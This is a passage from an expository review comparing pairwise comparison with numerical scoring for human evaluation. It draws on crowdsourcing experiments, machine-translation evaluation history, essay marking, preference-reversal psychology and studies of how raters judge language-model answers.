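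They conclude that the case is unproven, not wrong, and expect that supporting evidence exists in other fields. They are equally critical of the idea that expert comparisons are automatically valid. In one study they describe, students and teachers separately compared reports of a chemistry experiment. Both groups were highly reliable, at 0.893 and 0.874, but the students favoured factual recall and the teachers favoured scientific explanation. Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, replied that they had never thought comparison automatically valid and had spent years testing whether it was. Their reply does not address whether people are better at comparing than at scoring.

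### Seven tasks in two formats

Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested this directly in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They ran seven tasks with 100 people each and randomly gave each person a scoring version or a comparison version. In the age task, for instance, the scoring group estimated the ages of people in photographs, while the comparison group saw the photographs in pairs and chose the older person.

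Shah and colleagues turned each person's scores into comparisons so they could compare the two formats directly. If someone guessed an age of 34 for one photograph and 41 for the next, that counted as judging the second person older, and a tie counted as half an error. Five tasks had correct answers. For the other two, rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of search results, they measured error as how often people disagreed with each other.

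For estimating the distance between American cities, the 2014 paper reported 17% error in 84 seconds for comparison and 46% error in 305 seconds for scoring. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) and its journal version, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016), instead give 20% error and 144 seconds for scoring. The table uses the later figures throughout. Times are medians for the whole task.

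| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
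| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparison was faster than scoring in every task, taking between 44% and 73% of the time. It had lower error in six of the seven tasks, but the difference was large only for the circles and the piano notes. Differences of two to four percentage points are small for groups of about 50 people. The two tasks that involved judging text, spelling and taglines, show almost no difference in error. For taglines, comparison had slightly lower error in the 2014 table (29% against 31%) and slightly higher error in the later one. These two tasks are the most like judging an answer, so the experiments support the claim that comparing text is faster more strongly than the claim that it is more accurate.

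Comparing answers can take longer overall than scoring them, even when each judgement is quicker. Kelly and colleagues mention a study of science reports in which a comparison took 33 seconds and marking a report took 51. Kinnear and colleagues' rule of thumb is ten comparisons per item, which would take 330 seconds per report, compared with 51 seconds for a single mark.

### Why scores don't convert into equally good comparisons

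Someone looking at two circles can see which is bigger without knowing what fraction of the box either one fills. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two things by scoring each one and then comparing the scores. When people judged the areas of circles, direct comparison had 6% error, while comparison calculated from their area estimates had 17%. If people compared circles by estimating each area and subtracting, direct comparison could not be more accurate than the calculated one. This follows from the data processing inequality, a rule in information theory that no manipulation of data can add information about the thing measured.

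Each calculated comparison used two scores from the same person, which cancelled out that person's severity, so severity can't explain why direct comparison still did better on circles and piano notes. Part of the gap may come from rounding, since people who estimate areas in round numbers will produce ties, and each tie counts as half an error. A scale with finer steps might reduce that part of the gap.

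### How much better does comparison have to be?

Even if comparisons have lower error per judgement, they may not give better final estimates, because one comparison carries less information than one score. A verdict with two possible outcomes carries at most one bit, and only when both outcomes are equally likely. If A beats B 95% of the time, the verdict carries about 0.29 bits, because the evaluator could nearly have predicted it. A score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, though noise makes it carry much less information than the scale allows.

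Shah and colleagues set this loss against the lower noise in a theorem. Suppose an evaluator collects $n$ judgements of $d$ items, spread evenly, and $n$ is large. Scores have noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and comparisons follow Thurstone's Case V with noise $\sigma_o$ in the judged difference. The theorem concerns the average squared error per item that the best method of estimation would make in the least favourable case. For scores, it is exactly

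$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

This is the usual formula for the error of an average, since each item gets $n/d$ scores. For comparisons, the theorem gives only a range:

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \;\le\; \text{error} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

Here $\kappa = p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that an item at the top of the permitted quality range beats one at the bottom. The value of $\kappa$ is at most 0.25 and shrinks as the range widens, because one-sided comparisons provide little information about the size of a gap.

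The two formulas depend on $n$ and $d$ in the same way, so collecting more judgements improves both methods at the same rate. The choice between them therefore depends mainly on the noise in each and the range of quality. Shah and colleagues advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing.

The theorem is much less useful for calculating which method to choose, because its bounds are extremely loose. Even with $\kappa$ at 0.25, the upper bound is 400,000 times the lower one. Comparison is then certain to be better only if scores are at least about nine times as noisy as comparisons, and scoring only if comparisons are at least about 71 times as noisy as scores. Nearly every real task lies between these thresholds. Lee and Courtade have since improved the lower bounds in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*.

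When many items are almost equal in quality, a standard approximation gives a more practical threshold. For the same number of judgements, comparison gives the smaller error if $\sigma_o$ is below about 1.13 times $\sigma_c$. But each comparison requires reading two answers, so for the same number of readings, $\sigma_o$ must be below about 0.80 times $\sigma_c$.

A judge who compared two answers by scoring both and subtracting would have a ratio of 1.41 and fail both tests, so comparison needs some further advantage to pass. The journal version infers from the seven tasks that the ratio is generally below 1.41, but this doesn't establish whether it is low enough. Variation in severity can lower the ratio enough, because it adds noise to the scores when different judges score different answers. In the earlier example, where severity varies by one mark and noise by half a mark, the ratio is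 0.63 even if judges compare only by subtracting scores.

Shah and colleagues also checked the final estimates in three tasks. They repeatedly sampled five people from the group using each format, estimated the true values from those people's judgements, and measured the squared error and Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when the estimated order matches the true order and 0 when the two are unrelated.

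| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Tau, comparing | Tau, scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Scoring gave better estimates of spelling mistakes, where the two formats had similar error rates. The margin of 0.008 is much smaller than the variation between groups of five, so the formats were nearly tied. Comparison produced the better order in all three tasks. The result for city distances needs caution, because the tau of 0.085 from scores looks far too low given the revised error rate of 20%, which corresponds to a tau of 0.6 on the pairs used to calculate it.

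### What scores add when judges' scales differ

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that judges' scores can be worth using for more than their order, even if each judge's scale is arbitrarily distorted, provided that each judge gives better work a higher score. Many researchers conclude that only the order is worth using, because scores from different judges aren't comparable.

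In their simplest case, two judges each score one of two answers, assigned at random. Neither judge compares the answers, so a method that uses only rankings can do no better than chance. Picking the answer with the higher score doesn't reliably help either. Of the two judges from the start of this section, the first always gives the higher score, whichever answer they judge, so this rule is right half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule is guaranteed to do better than chance.

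A rule that includes some randomness can. It favours the answer with the higher score, and does so more strongly when the gap is larger. One version picks the higher-scored answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{g}{1+g}\right)$$

where $g$ is the gap between the scores. With the same two judges, there are two equally likely cases.

| Who scores what | Scores | Gap | Chance of picking A, the better answer |
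| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First judge scores A, second scores B | A 8, B 4 | 4 | 90% |
| First judge scores B, second scores A | A 5, B 7 | 2 | 17% |

The average is 53%, slightly better than a coin flip. The rule works because each judge would give A a higher mark than B, so A's two possible marks add up to more than B's (8 + 5 against 7 + 4). A's lead when the assignment favours A (8 − 4) must therefore be larger than B's lead when the assignment favours B (7 − 5). This makes the rule more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even without information about which judge is lenient. The same reasoning works for any pair of increasing scales.

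Wang and Shah show that however many judges there are, choosing the answer with the higher mean or median score can be no better than guessing. For example, one judge's marks may be so high that they decide the mean. Pairing the scores, applying the random rule to each pair and following the majority always beats guessing. Wang and Shah extend this result to ranking many items when each judge scores two of them. If every order is equally likely beforehand, their method is more likely to recover the whole order than any method that uses only the rankings.

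The guaranteed advantage may be very small, and the rule loses accuracy if the judges' scales do match, because it sometimes ignores the higher score when that score is always right. In a simulation with two judges, the version above reduced the error of random guessing by about 25% when both judges marked accurately, while trusting the higher score would have removed all of it. When one judge added a full point to every mark, the version above reduced the error by about 9%, and trusting the higher score did not reduce it at all.

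Wang and Shah's main results also assume that a judge's marks always match the order that judge would rank the work in. They think this is reasonable for peer review and laboratory studies, where people take their time, but not for quick online tasks like those of Shah and colleagues. Experts who read long answers carefully are closer to peer reviewers. An evaluator who employs them can ask them to mark each answer as well as choose the one they prefer, which adds little work once they have read both.

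## What happens when the two methods are tested side by side?

Most language studies that directly test comparison against scoring use machine translations or other computer-written text. A translation has no single correct wording, so these tests are closer to question answering than Shah and colleagues' tasks with circles and piano notes. But evaluators usually judge translations one sentence at a time, and the source text determines what each sentence should contain.

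### The 2007 translation workshop

*(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) describes a workshop that tested systems translating between English and four other languages. More than 100 people spent 330 hours making some 81,000 judgements. In the scoring format, they gave each translation a mark out of five for fluency and another for adequacy, which is how much of the reference translation's meaning it conveyed. In the ranking format, they ranked translations of the same sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed. They also ranked translations of highlighted phrases of up to 15 words.

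| Format | Raw agreement between judges | Kappa between judges | Kappa for one judge repeating the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marks for fluency | 40.0% | 0.250 | 0.537 |
| Marks for adequacy | 38.0% | 0.226 | 0.468 |
| Fluency marks converted to rankings | 52.0% | 0.281 | 0.535 |
| Adequacy marks converted to rankings | 53.8% | 0.307 | 0.544 |
| Ranking sentences | 58.2% | 0.373 | 0.623 |
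| Ranking phrases | 69.3% | 0.540 | 0.738 |

Judges agreed more when they ranked sentences than when they marked them, but part of the gain didn't require a new task. Average kappa for the fluency and adequacy marks rose from 0.24 to 0.29 when only the order of the marks was kept. Asking judges to rank the sentences raised it to 0.37, but this also changed the question, since they ranked overall quality but marked fluency and adequacy separately.

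In every format, the judge saw the source sentence, a reference translation and up to five systems' translations on one screen, so the reference can't explain the difference in agreement. Judges could also compare translations while marking them, and Callison-Burch and colleagues suspected that many did. The advantage of comparison over marking each translation alone may therefore be larger than the workshop measured.

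Ranking took an average of 20 seconds per sentence and marking took 26, which Callison-Burch and colleagues gave as another reason to replace marks with rankings. But the 26 seconds covered two marks, so a single mark may have been quicker than a ranking. Ranking phrases took 11 seconds and produced the best agreement, which suggests the length of the text matters as well as the format.

Ye, Zhou and Lin (2007) reached a similar conclusion in *Sentence Level Machine Translation Evaluation as a Ranking Problem*, using existing marks for Chinese–English translations. Kappa for these marks was negative, so the judges agreed less often than chance would predict. When Ye and colleagues looked only at which of two translations each judge had marked higher, two judges agreed on 45.3% of pairs, and three judges on 23.4%. Random choices among "better", "worse" and "equal" would give 33% and 11%.

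The study also reports a much higher figure of 92.6%, which counts two judges as consistent unless they prefer opposite translations. Judges choosing at random would count as consistent 78% of the time. The judges gave marks rather than rankings, and the study took the order from those marks. The results therefore support using the order of judges' marks when their scales differ, but don't show that judges do better when asked to compare.

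### Clarity and fluency

In *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, Belz and Kow (2010) ran three pairs of experiments on computer-written text, with one group of people scoring texts and another comparing them. The comparison group moved a slider towards the text they preferred, and further for a stronger preference. Belz and Kow measured agreement between judges with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges produce the same rank order and 0 when their orders show no agreement.

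| Texts | Quality judged | W, scoring | W, comparing | Number of trials, scoring | Number of trials, comparing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia passages | Clarity | 0.543 | 0.717 | 300 | 300 |
| Wikipedia passages | Fluency | 0.760 | 0.725 | 300 | 300 |
| Weather forecasts | Clarity | 0.497 | 0.626 | 484 | 1,210 |
| Weather forecasts | Readability | 0.533 | 0.542 | 484 | 1,210 |
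| Descriptions of pictures | Clarity | 0.471 | 0.573 | 896 | 3,136 |
| Descriptions of pictures | Fluency | 0.676 | 0.654 | 896 | 3,136 |

Comparison improved agreement about clarity in all three experiments but made little difference for fluency or readability. Belz and Kow suggest that people found clarity harder to judge from one text alone. If so, the benefit of comparison depends on which quality people are judging, and an evaluator who asks people which answer reads better may gain little from it.

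They also found more statistically significant differences between systems with comparison than with scoring. For the forecasts and picture descriptions, the number rose from 69 to 107 out of 166, but those experiments had 2.5 and 3.5 times as many comparisons as scores. In the Wikipedia experiment, which had equal numbers of trials for the two methods, it rose only from 46 to 50 out of 90. Every comparison in that experiment was with the original human-written passage.

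The slider results suggest that comparisons can record how strongly people prefer the winner, since people expressed this fairly consistently. Sliders worked less well for scoring. When people scored picture descriptions on a slider with no numbers, the clarity scores depended more on the judge than on the system that wrote the description.

### Choosing the best and worst of four

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, tested best–worst scaling, a form of comparison that gets more information from each judgement. A judge sees four items and picks the best and the worst, which settles five of the six possible pairs and leaves only the order of the middle two unknown. An item's score is the percentage of times judges chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst.

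Kiritchenko and Mohammad asked online workers to judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. They collected about 64,000 judgements with each method, using a nine-point scale for the ratings. They had no true values to check against, so they measured whether the results repeated. They split the judgements randomly into two halves, calculated scores from each half, and correlated the two rank orders. The table gives the average correlations over 100 such splits.

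| Terms | Best–worst scaling | Rating scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 3,207 terms | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Phrases with words such as "might" or "should" | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with a negation | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 |

The difference was small for the whole list and very large for positive phrases with a negation. Terms that range from very negative to very positive are easy to put in roughly the right order, so even noisy ratings correlate well. The 83 phrases in the last row all have positive scores, and noise matters more within this narrower range. Even when the same worker rated a term twice, 37% of the ratings changed, by an average of 1.27 points.

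Best–worst scaling reached a reliability of 0.95 with three judgements per term, while the rating scale needed ten. But a worker reads four terms for each best–worst judgement, so three judgements per term require 12 readings, compared with 10 for the rating scale. This hardly matters for single words, but with answers of several paragraphs, reading would take up most of the judge's time and the saving could disappear. The judge would also have to keep four long answers in mind at once.

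### Why translation evaluators went back to scores

Machine translation, perhaps the field with the most experience of ranking computer-written text, went back to scoring. The translation workshop, which became the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), adopted ranking in 2007 and used it every year until 2016. That year it tried a method called direct assessment alongside ranking, and soon made it the main method. In the original direct assessment test of meaning, a judge sees one translation and a reference, and moves a slider from 0 to 100 to show how well the translation expresses the reference's meaning.

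One reason WMT moved from ranking to direct assessment was the time that judging took. WMT's *Direct Assessment* (2016), a set of slides on the change, estimates that ranking took about eight hours of work per system and that direct assessment might take two and a half. The time mattered because participants in the competition did most of the judging. The 2016 rankings took 150 people a total of 939 hours.

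Direct assessment also made it easier to find judges. Judges compare the translation with a reference in the same language, so they don't need to understand the source. This meant WMT could hire online workers for all translations into English, and researchers had to judge only the languages for which it couldn't find workers.

The change had little effect on the systems' results, with correlations between the two methods ranging from 0.92 to 0.997 across seven language pairs. Ranking was still unreliable for individual sentences after years of practice. The average kappa between judges varied between 0.26 and 0.41 from 2012 to 2016, much the same as the 0.37 in 2007.

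Slider scores may rank systems well even if judges agree poorly on individual translations. If each judge scores translations from many systems, the evaluator can adjust for the judge's severity, as Callison-Burch and colleagues did with the marks in 2007. Averaging over several hundred translations then removes much of the remaining noise. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* that direct assessment needs at least 15 judgements to score a single translation reliably.

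Song and colleagues describe how, as machine translation improved, direct assessment began to rank high-quality human translations below machine ones, which researchers took to be a mistake. Hiring more online workers would not have helped if they all missed the same subtle errors. In 2021, WMT introduced Multidimensional Quality Metrics, in which experts read each translation in context and mark every error with its type and severity. A formula then calculates the score, subtracting one point for a minor error, a tenth of a point for a minor punctuation error, and usually five points for a major error.

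Experts still disagree about where an error starts and ends and how serious it is. Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025* reports that one response is to have another expert, or the same one, review and correct the marks.

This history shows that comparison isn't always the better choice, but it doesn't contradict the idea that people compare more consistently than they score. WMT gave up ranking because scores cost less to collect and put the systems in nearly the same order. It later gave up quick scores because they missed errors, though the same workers might also have missed those errors in a quick ranking. Direct assessment's original test of meaning also involved some comparison, since the judge scored each translation against a reference.

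### Marking errors side by side

Song and colleagues brought comparison back into this expert method. Professional translators judged Chinese–English and English–German translations in three formats. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two translations without marking errors. In the last format, they could also call a translation "much better" or say the two were about the same.

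The same three translators judged each text in all three formats, so differences between judges cannot explain differences between the formats. Song and colleagues turned every result into "better", "worse" or "tied" before calculating Krippendorff's alpha. They left out the texts judged by one Chinese–English translator, who had marked far more errors than anyone else.

| | Errors marked separately | Errors marked side by side | Winner chosen |
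| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Alpha, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| Time per translation | Baseline | About 20% more | About 60% less |

Choosing a winner hardly improved agreement. Marking errors side by side improved it more, especially for English–German. Song and colleagues suggest that translators who choose a winner have to weigh accuracy against style in their heads, and may do so differently from one another. Marking the errors makes the reasons explicit, and the formula applies the same weights for everyone.

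Seeing both translations also helps translators mark errors consistently. If two equally bad translations contain the same serious error and a translator marks it in only one, the formula scores them five points apart. When two translations shared a stretch of text with an error in it, translators who worked on them separately marked the error in both only 27% of the time for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. When translators saw both translations side by side, the figures were 68% and 79%.

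Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because a person who sees the same mistake twice on one screen will probably mark it twice. But consistency also rose between translations that had not appeared together, from 27% to 47% and from 46% to 64%. Song and colleagues think that comparing translations may have sharpened the translators' standards. The translators also did the separate marking in 2023 and the other two tasks in 2024, so extra experience could explain part of the rise.

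Choosing a winner separated systems well, although it did little to improve agreement. Song and colleagues tested ten pairs of systems, five for each language pair. Choosing a winner found a significant difference (at the 5% level) in eight of them, compared with six for each kind of error marking, and took much less time. Translators can disagree about many individual sentences but still favour one system when their verdicts are averaged over a few hundred sentences. The exception was an English–German pair with 37% ties, where choosing a winner ranked the systems in the opposite order to both kinds of error marking, though the difference it found was not significant.

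Long answers may be harder to compare, judging from an earlier version of the paper in which Song and colleagues divided the texts into three groups by length. These are the alphas for English–German.

| Average length of source text | Errors marked separately | Errors marked side by side | Winner chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 words | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 73 words | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
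| 129 words | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

For the longest texts, judges agreed less when they chose a winner than when they marked errors in each text separately. However, each group contains only about 35 texts, and agreement was almost the same in the two formats for the longest Chinese–English texts, at 0.21 and 0.20. Still, 129 words is short for an answer from a current question-answering system. An evaluator of longer answers could ask judges to mark errors in both answers before they choose, because Song and colleagues' results suggest that comparison helps most when judges are marking errors.

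### Essay marking and the number of readers

The reliabilities reported for comparing essays, from 0.73 to 0.99, are mostly much higher than these values of kappa and alpha, but the two kinds of figure can't be compared directly. The reliabilities describe a final ranking based on many readings of each essay, whereas kappa and alpha describe how well individual verdicts match.

Benton and Gallacher (2018) put the challenge in the title of their article, *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* They ask whether the high reliability comes from comparing essays or simply from having more people judge each one. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, shows how much difference extra markers could make. If a single mark has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ independent marks has reliability

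$$R = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Suppose one teacher's mark has a reliability of 0.6. The average of two teachers' marks would have a reliability of 0.75, and the average of 20 would reach 0.97, the same as Whitehouse and Pollitt reported for their geography essays. Kinnear and colleagues' rule also gives each essay about 20 readings, so ordinary marking could reach very high reliability too if schools paid for as many readings.

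Judges often read faster when comparing than when marking, so a fair test should also consider time. At the speeds in the study of science reports that Kelly and colleagues mention, ten comparisons take about as long as six marks. If a single mark again has a reliability of 0.6, six marks together would have a reliability of 0.90, well within the range for comparison. The 0.6 is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that markers are independent, which they would not be if they shared a prejudice. Still, it shows why high reliability alone is not evidence in favour of comparison.

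### Paintings and model answers

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts both score and compare 150 Chinese paintings. Five experts judged each painting on qualities such as composition and brush technique. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between the experts' rankings, was 0.795 for comparison and 0.697 for scoring. However, for each quality, each expert compared a painting about 24 times but scored it only once. When Zhao and colleagues converted the scores into verdicts on the same pairs, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several judges, was 0.373 for comparison and 0.306 for scoring.

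Comparison therefore has a real but modest advantage, but it took much longer. The experts spent about 108 hours comparing and 7 hours scoring. In the time spent on comparison, more than 70 experts could have scored each painting instead of five. Zhao and colleagues use both kinds of judgement in their final scores. They take the order mainly from the comparisons and set the scale using paintings whose scores the experts agreed on.

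A small study of question answering found a similar difference in the time the methods took. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, tested several methods on eight answers to one question about a workplace web page. The answers came from four language models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest. Five people used each method. Rating the answers took an average of 26 minutes, best–worst scaling took 38, and comparing all 28 pairs took 61.

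GPT-4 ranked first under every method, but the order of the other models varied. With five people per method, that variation could easily be due to chance. The participants' comments are more useful. Three of the five who compared pairs found the work tedious, and some began to skim because they kept seeing the same texts. An evaluator can avoid this repetition by giving each judge pairs from many different questions.

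### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair test of the two methods should account for how long each judgement takes. In Song and colleagues' study, a translator could choose three winners in the time it took to mark errors side by side in one pair. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one verdict, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough estimate for the English–German results. Three translators choosing winners would have a combined reliability of about 0.49, compared with 0.36 for one translator marking errors. By this estimate, choosing winners gives more reliable results for the same amount of translator time, but it doesn't show the evaluator what was wrong with the losing translation.

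The frequency of ties can also change the result. Callison-Burch and colleagues calculated kappa for rankings assuming that ties were as common as wins for either side. If only a tenth of verdicts were ties and the rest were evenly split, judges would agree by chance 41.5% of the time instead of 33.3%. Kappa for ranking sentences would then fall from 0.37 to 0.29, roughly the published figure for marks converted to rankings. A fair test should therefore report how often ties occurred in each format and calculate chance agreement from those rates.

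Agreement also depends on how close the items are in quality, even when the format and the judges stay the same. Suppose two judges independently compare the same pair of answers, with no ties, and the noise in each judge's comparison has a standard deviation of one unit. The judges will agree 50% of the time if the answers are equally good, 73% if one is better by one unit, and 96% if it is better by two units.

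Song and colleagues chose pairs of systems that an automatic measure could not distinguish, which helps explain why their alphas were low in every format. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's list ranged from very negative to very positive words, and both of their methods scored at least 0.95. Someone evaluating two leading question-answering systems will probably also be comparing systems that are hard to tell apart, and should plan for agreement closer to 0.24 than to 0.95.

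## Does preferring an answer mean that it is the better answer?

The differences between scoring and comparing described so far are mostly in noise, which more judgements can reduce. But the format can also change which of two things people favour, and adding judges does not remove that effect.

### Two dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The evaluability hypothesis*, asked students to imagine that they were music majors who wanted a used music dictionary and planned to spend between $10 and $50. Some saw one dictionary and others saw two, and all said how much they would pay.

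| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average offer from students who saw one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| Average offer from students who saw both | $19 | $27 |

Hsee explains the reversal by how easy each quality is to judge alone. Few students know how many entries a music dictionary usually has, so they have trouble judging whether 10,000 is a lot, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. When students see the two dictionaries side by side, they can easily tell that one has twice as many entries.

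Hsee (1998) later found that people who saw one set of dinnerware at a time valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more highly. A review by Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein describes many such preference reversals and explains them in the same way.

An answer's coverage is also hard to judge without another answer to compare it with. A judge who reads only system A's sentence about summer may not notice that it leaves out the longer days. System B's paragraph mentions them, so a judge who reads both can see the omission. Comparison is therefore fairer in this respect, as it was with the dictionaries.

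But the judge can also see that B's answer is about four times as long, and may give that length too much weight. A's answer doesn't help the judge spot B's false sentence about distance, because it doesn't mention distance. The dinnerware example is a poor guide here because the owner of a broken plate can throw it away and keep the rest, while someone who reads a false sentence may not know which one to discard.

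People who use a question-answering system normally see one answer at a time, so they may never notice a difference that would decide a side-by-side comparison. Psychologists use the term distinction bias for the tendency to see options as more different when they are side by side. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, accepts that some important qualities are much easier to assess side by side, but argues that the experiments leave open whether people judge reliably either way, with options together or separate.

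### Do marks and comparisons pick the same winner?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for such reversals in judgements of language models' answers. Online workers rated answers from 1 to 7 or compared them in pairs, with ties allowed. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small model now long outdated. The table shows how the ratings and comparisons matched on 500 pairs, using the combined judgements of three people for each format.

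| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first answer wins | Comparison: second answer wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marks: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Marks: first answer higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Marks: second answer higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave different results for about 59% of pairs, usually because one produced a tie and the other a winner. They produced opposite winners for 14.2% of pairs, about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

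Even that figure doesn't show that the format changed anyone's mind, because different people did the marking and the comparing. The right baseline is how often two groups disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues report that one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, marks and comparisons in the table matched 63.1% of the time. So judgements differed about as much between formats as they did between people using the same format. If noise were the only cause, the match between formats should have been somewhat higher, because it has three people on each side. The format may therefore have had a real effect, but probably a much smaller one than 59% suggests.

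The individual cases are better evidence of how the format can matter. One task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words containing the word "peeling". Neither answer had a blank, and the second was twice the permitted length. People who marked the answers separately gave the first a 4 and the second a 2. Two of the three people who compared them preferred the second. One of the two preferred it because it made a riddle and the first was "kind of boring in comparison". When both answers have the same kind of fault, a judge has little reason to choose between them on that basis, even if the fault is worse in one, and so decides on something else, such as which answer is more fun to read.

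The choice of format also affected a comparison between two systems. Bansal and colleagues built systems that each wrote 64 answers to a question and submitted the one its scoring model rated highest. One scoring model was trained on marks and the other on comparisons. When people compared the submitted answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the system trained on comparisons won 45.1% of the time and the system trained on marks won 39.2%. When people gave marks instead, the system trained on marks was ahead by 0.7 percentage points. With 553 questions, that lead is well within sampling error, so the marks do not contradict the comparisons, but they show no difference where the comparisons show a fairly large one.

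Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, tested whether direct comparisons and comparisons calculated from scores come from the same distribution. They used 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 calculated ones from six of the tasks that Shah and colleagues ran on Mechanical Turk. If the distributions are the same, it doesn't matter which comparisons are labelled "direct" and which "calculated", so the test shuffles the labels many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. For all six tasks together, the p-value was 0.003, so a difference that large would rarely arise by chance.

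| Task | p-value |
| --- | --- |
| Ages from photographs | 0.001 |
| Quality of taglines | 0.083 |
| Relevance of search results | 0.187 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.514 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.657 |
| Distances between cities | 0.750 |

Only the photographs show a clear difference. Combining the other five p-values by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling tests, gives about 0.35, which is no evidence of a difference. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the formats differ more in subjective tasks, since the three lowest values belong to ages, taglines and search results. That is possible, but a person's age has a correct answer, and a larger sample can lower a p-value even when the difference is no larger. The test also treats all verdicts as independent, although each person gave several.

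The results from the two formats can differ significantly even when both favour the same item. Suppose that the older of two people wins 80% of direct comparisons and 65% of those calculated from scores. Both formats put the same person first, but direct comparison is less noisy. To find out whether the format changes the winner, an evaluator has to look for pairs in which the item that usually wins in one format usually loses in the other.

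### Confident answers and missed errors

People can also favour the wrong answer in both formats, if something other than quality influences them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied this with online workers who saw two answers at a time and gave each a score from 1 to 5. Other workers checked the same answers for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less.

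In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of the answers by giving the models hidden instructions. They then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves, as experts, to estimate how many factual errors the workers had missed. The table leaves out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to workers | Answers with factual errors, according to experts |
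| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the experts found the most. Each expert percentage comes from only about 50 or 60 answers, so the differences between the three percentages are uncertain. The gap between the workers and the experts is much clearer. With no instruction, the workers reported about a fifth as many errors as the experts, and with assertive answers they reported about a tenth as many.

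In the first experiment, the workers agreed fairly well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure related to kappa. But judges who rarely notice errors will mostly agree that there are none.

Assertive answers also got higher overall scores. The correlation between assertiveness and quality, as judged by separate groups of workers, was 0.68. This does not prove that tone alone raised the scores, because the instruction to be cautious sometimes made answers less useful as well as less confident. For example, one cautious answer to a request for a sloe gin recipe professed ignorance and explained how to make ordinary gin. A fairer test of tone would change the wording but not the content.

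These workers gave scores, so their mistakes did not come from having to choose between answers. Comparison might help them if a contradiction between the answers prompted them to check, or mislead them if a confident answer looked even better next to a hesitant one. The experiment cannot show whether comparison helps or hurts, because everyone saw two answers and scored both.

### Length and formatting in public votes

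The evidence on length is mixed. Hosking and colleagues found that workers preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. Bansal and colleagues found no preference, with winning and losing answers both averaging 49.5 words. But they had capped answers at 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), which left little room for lengths to differ, and they warn against concluding that people in general don't prefer longer answers.

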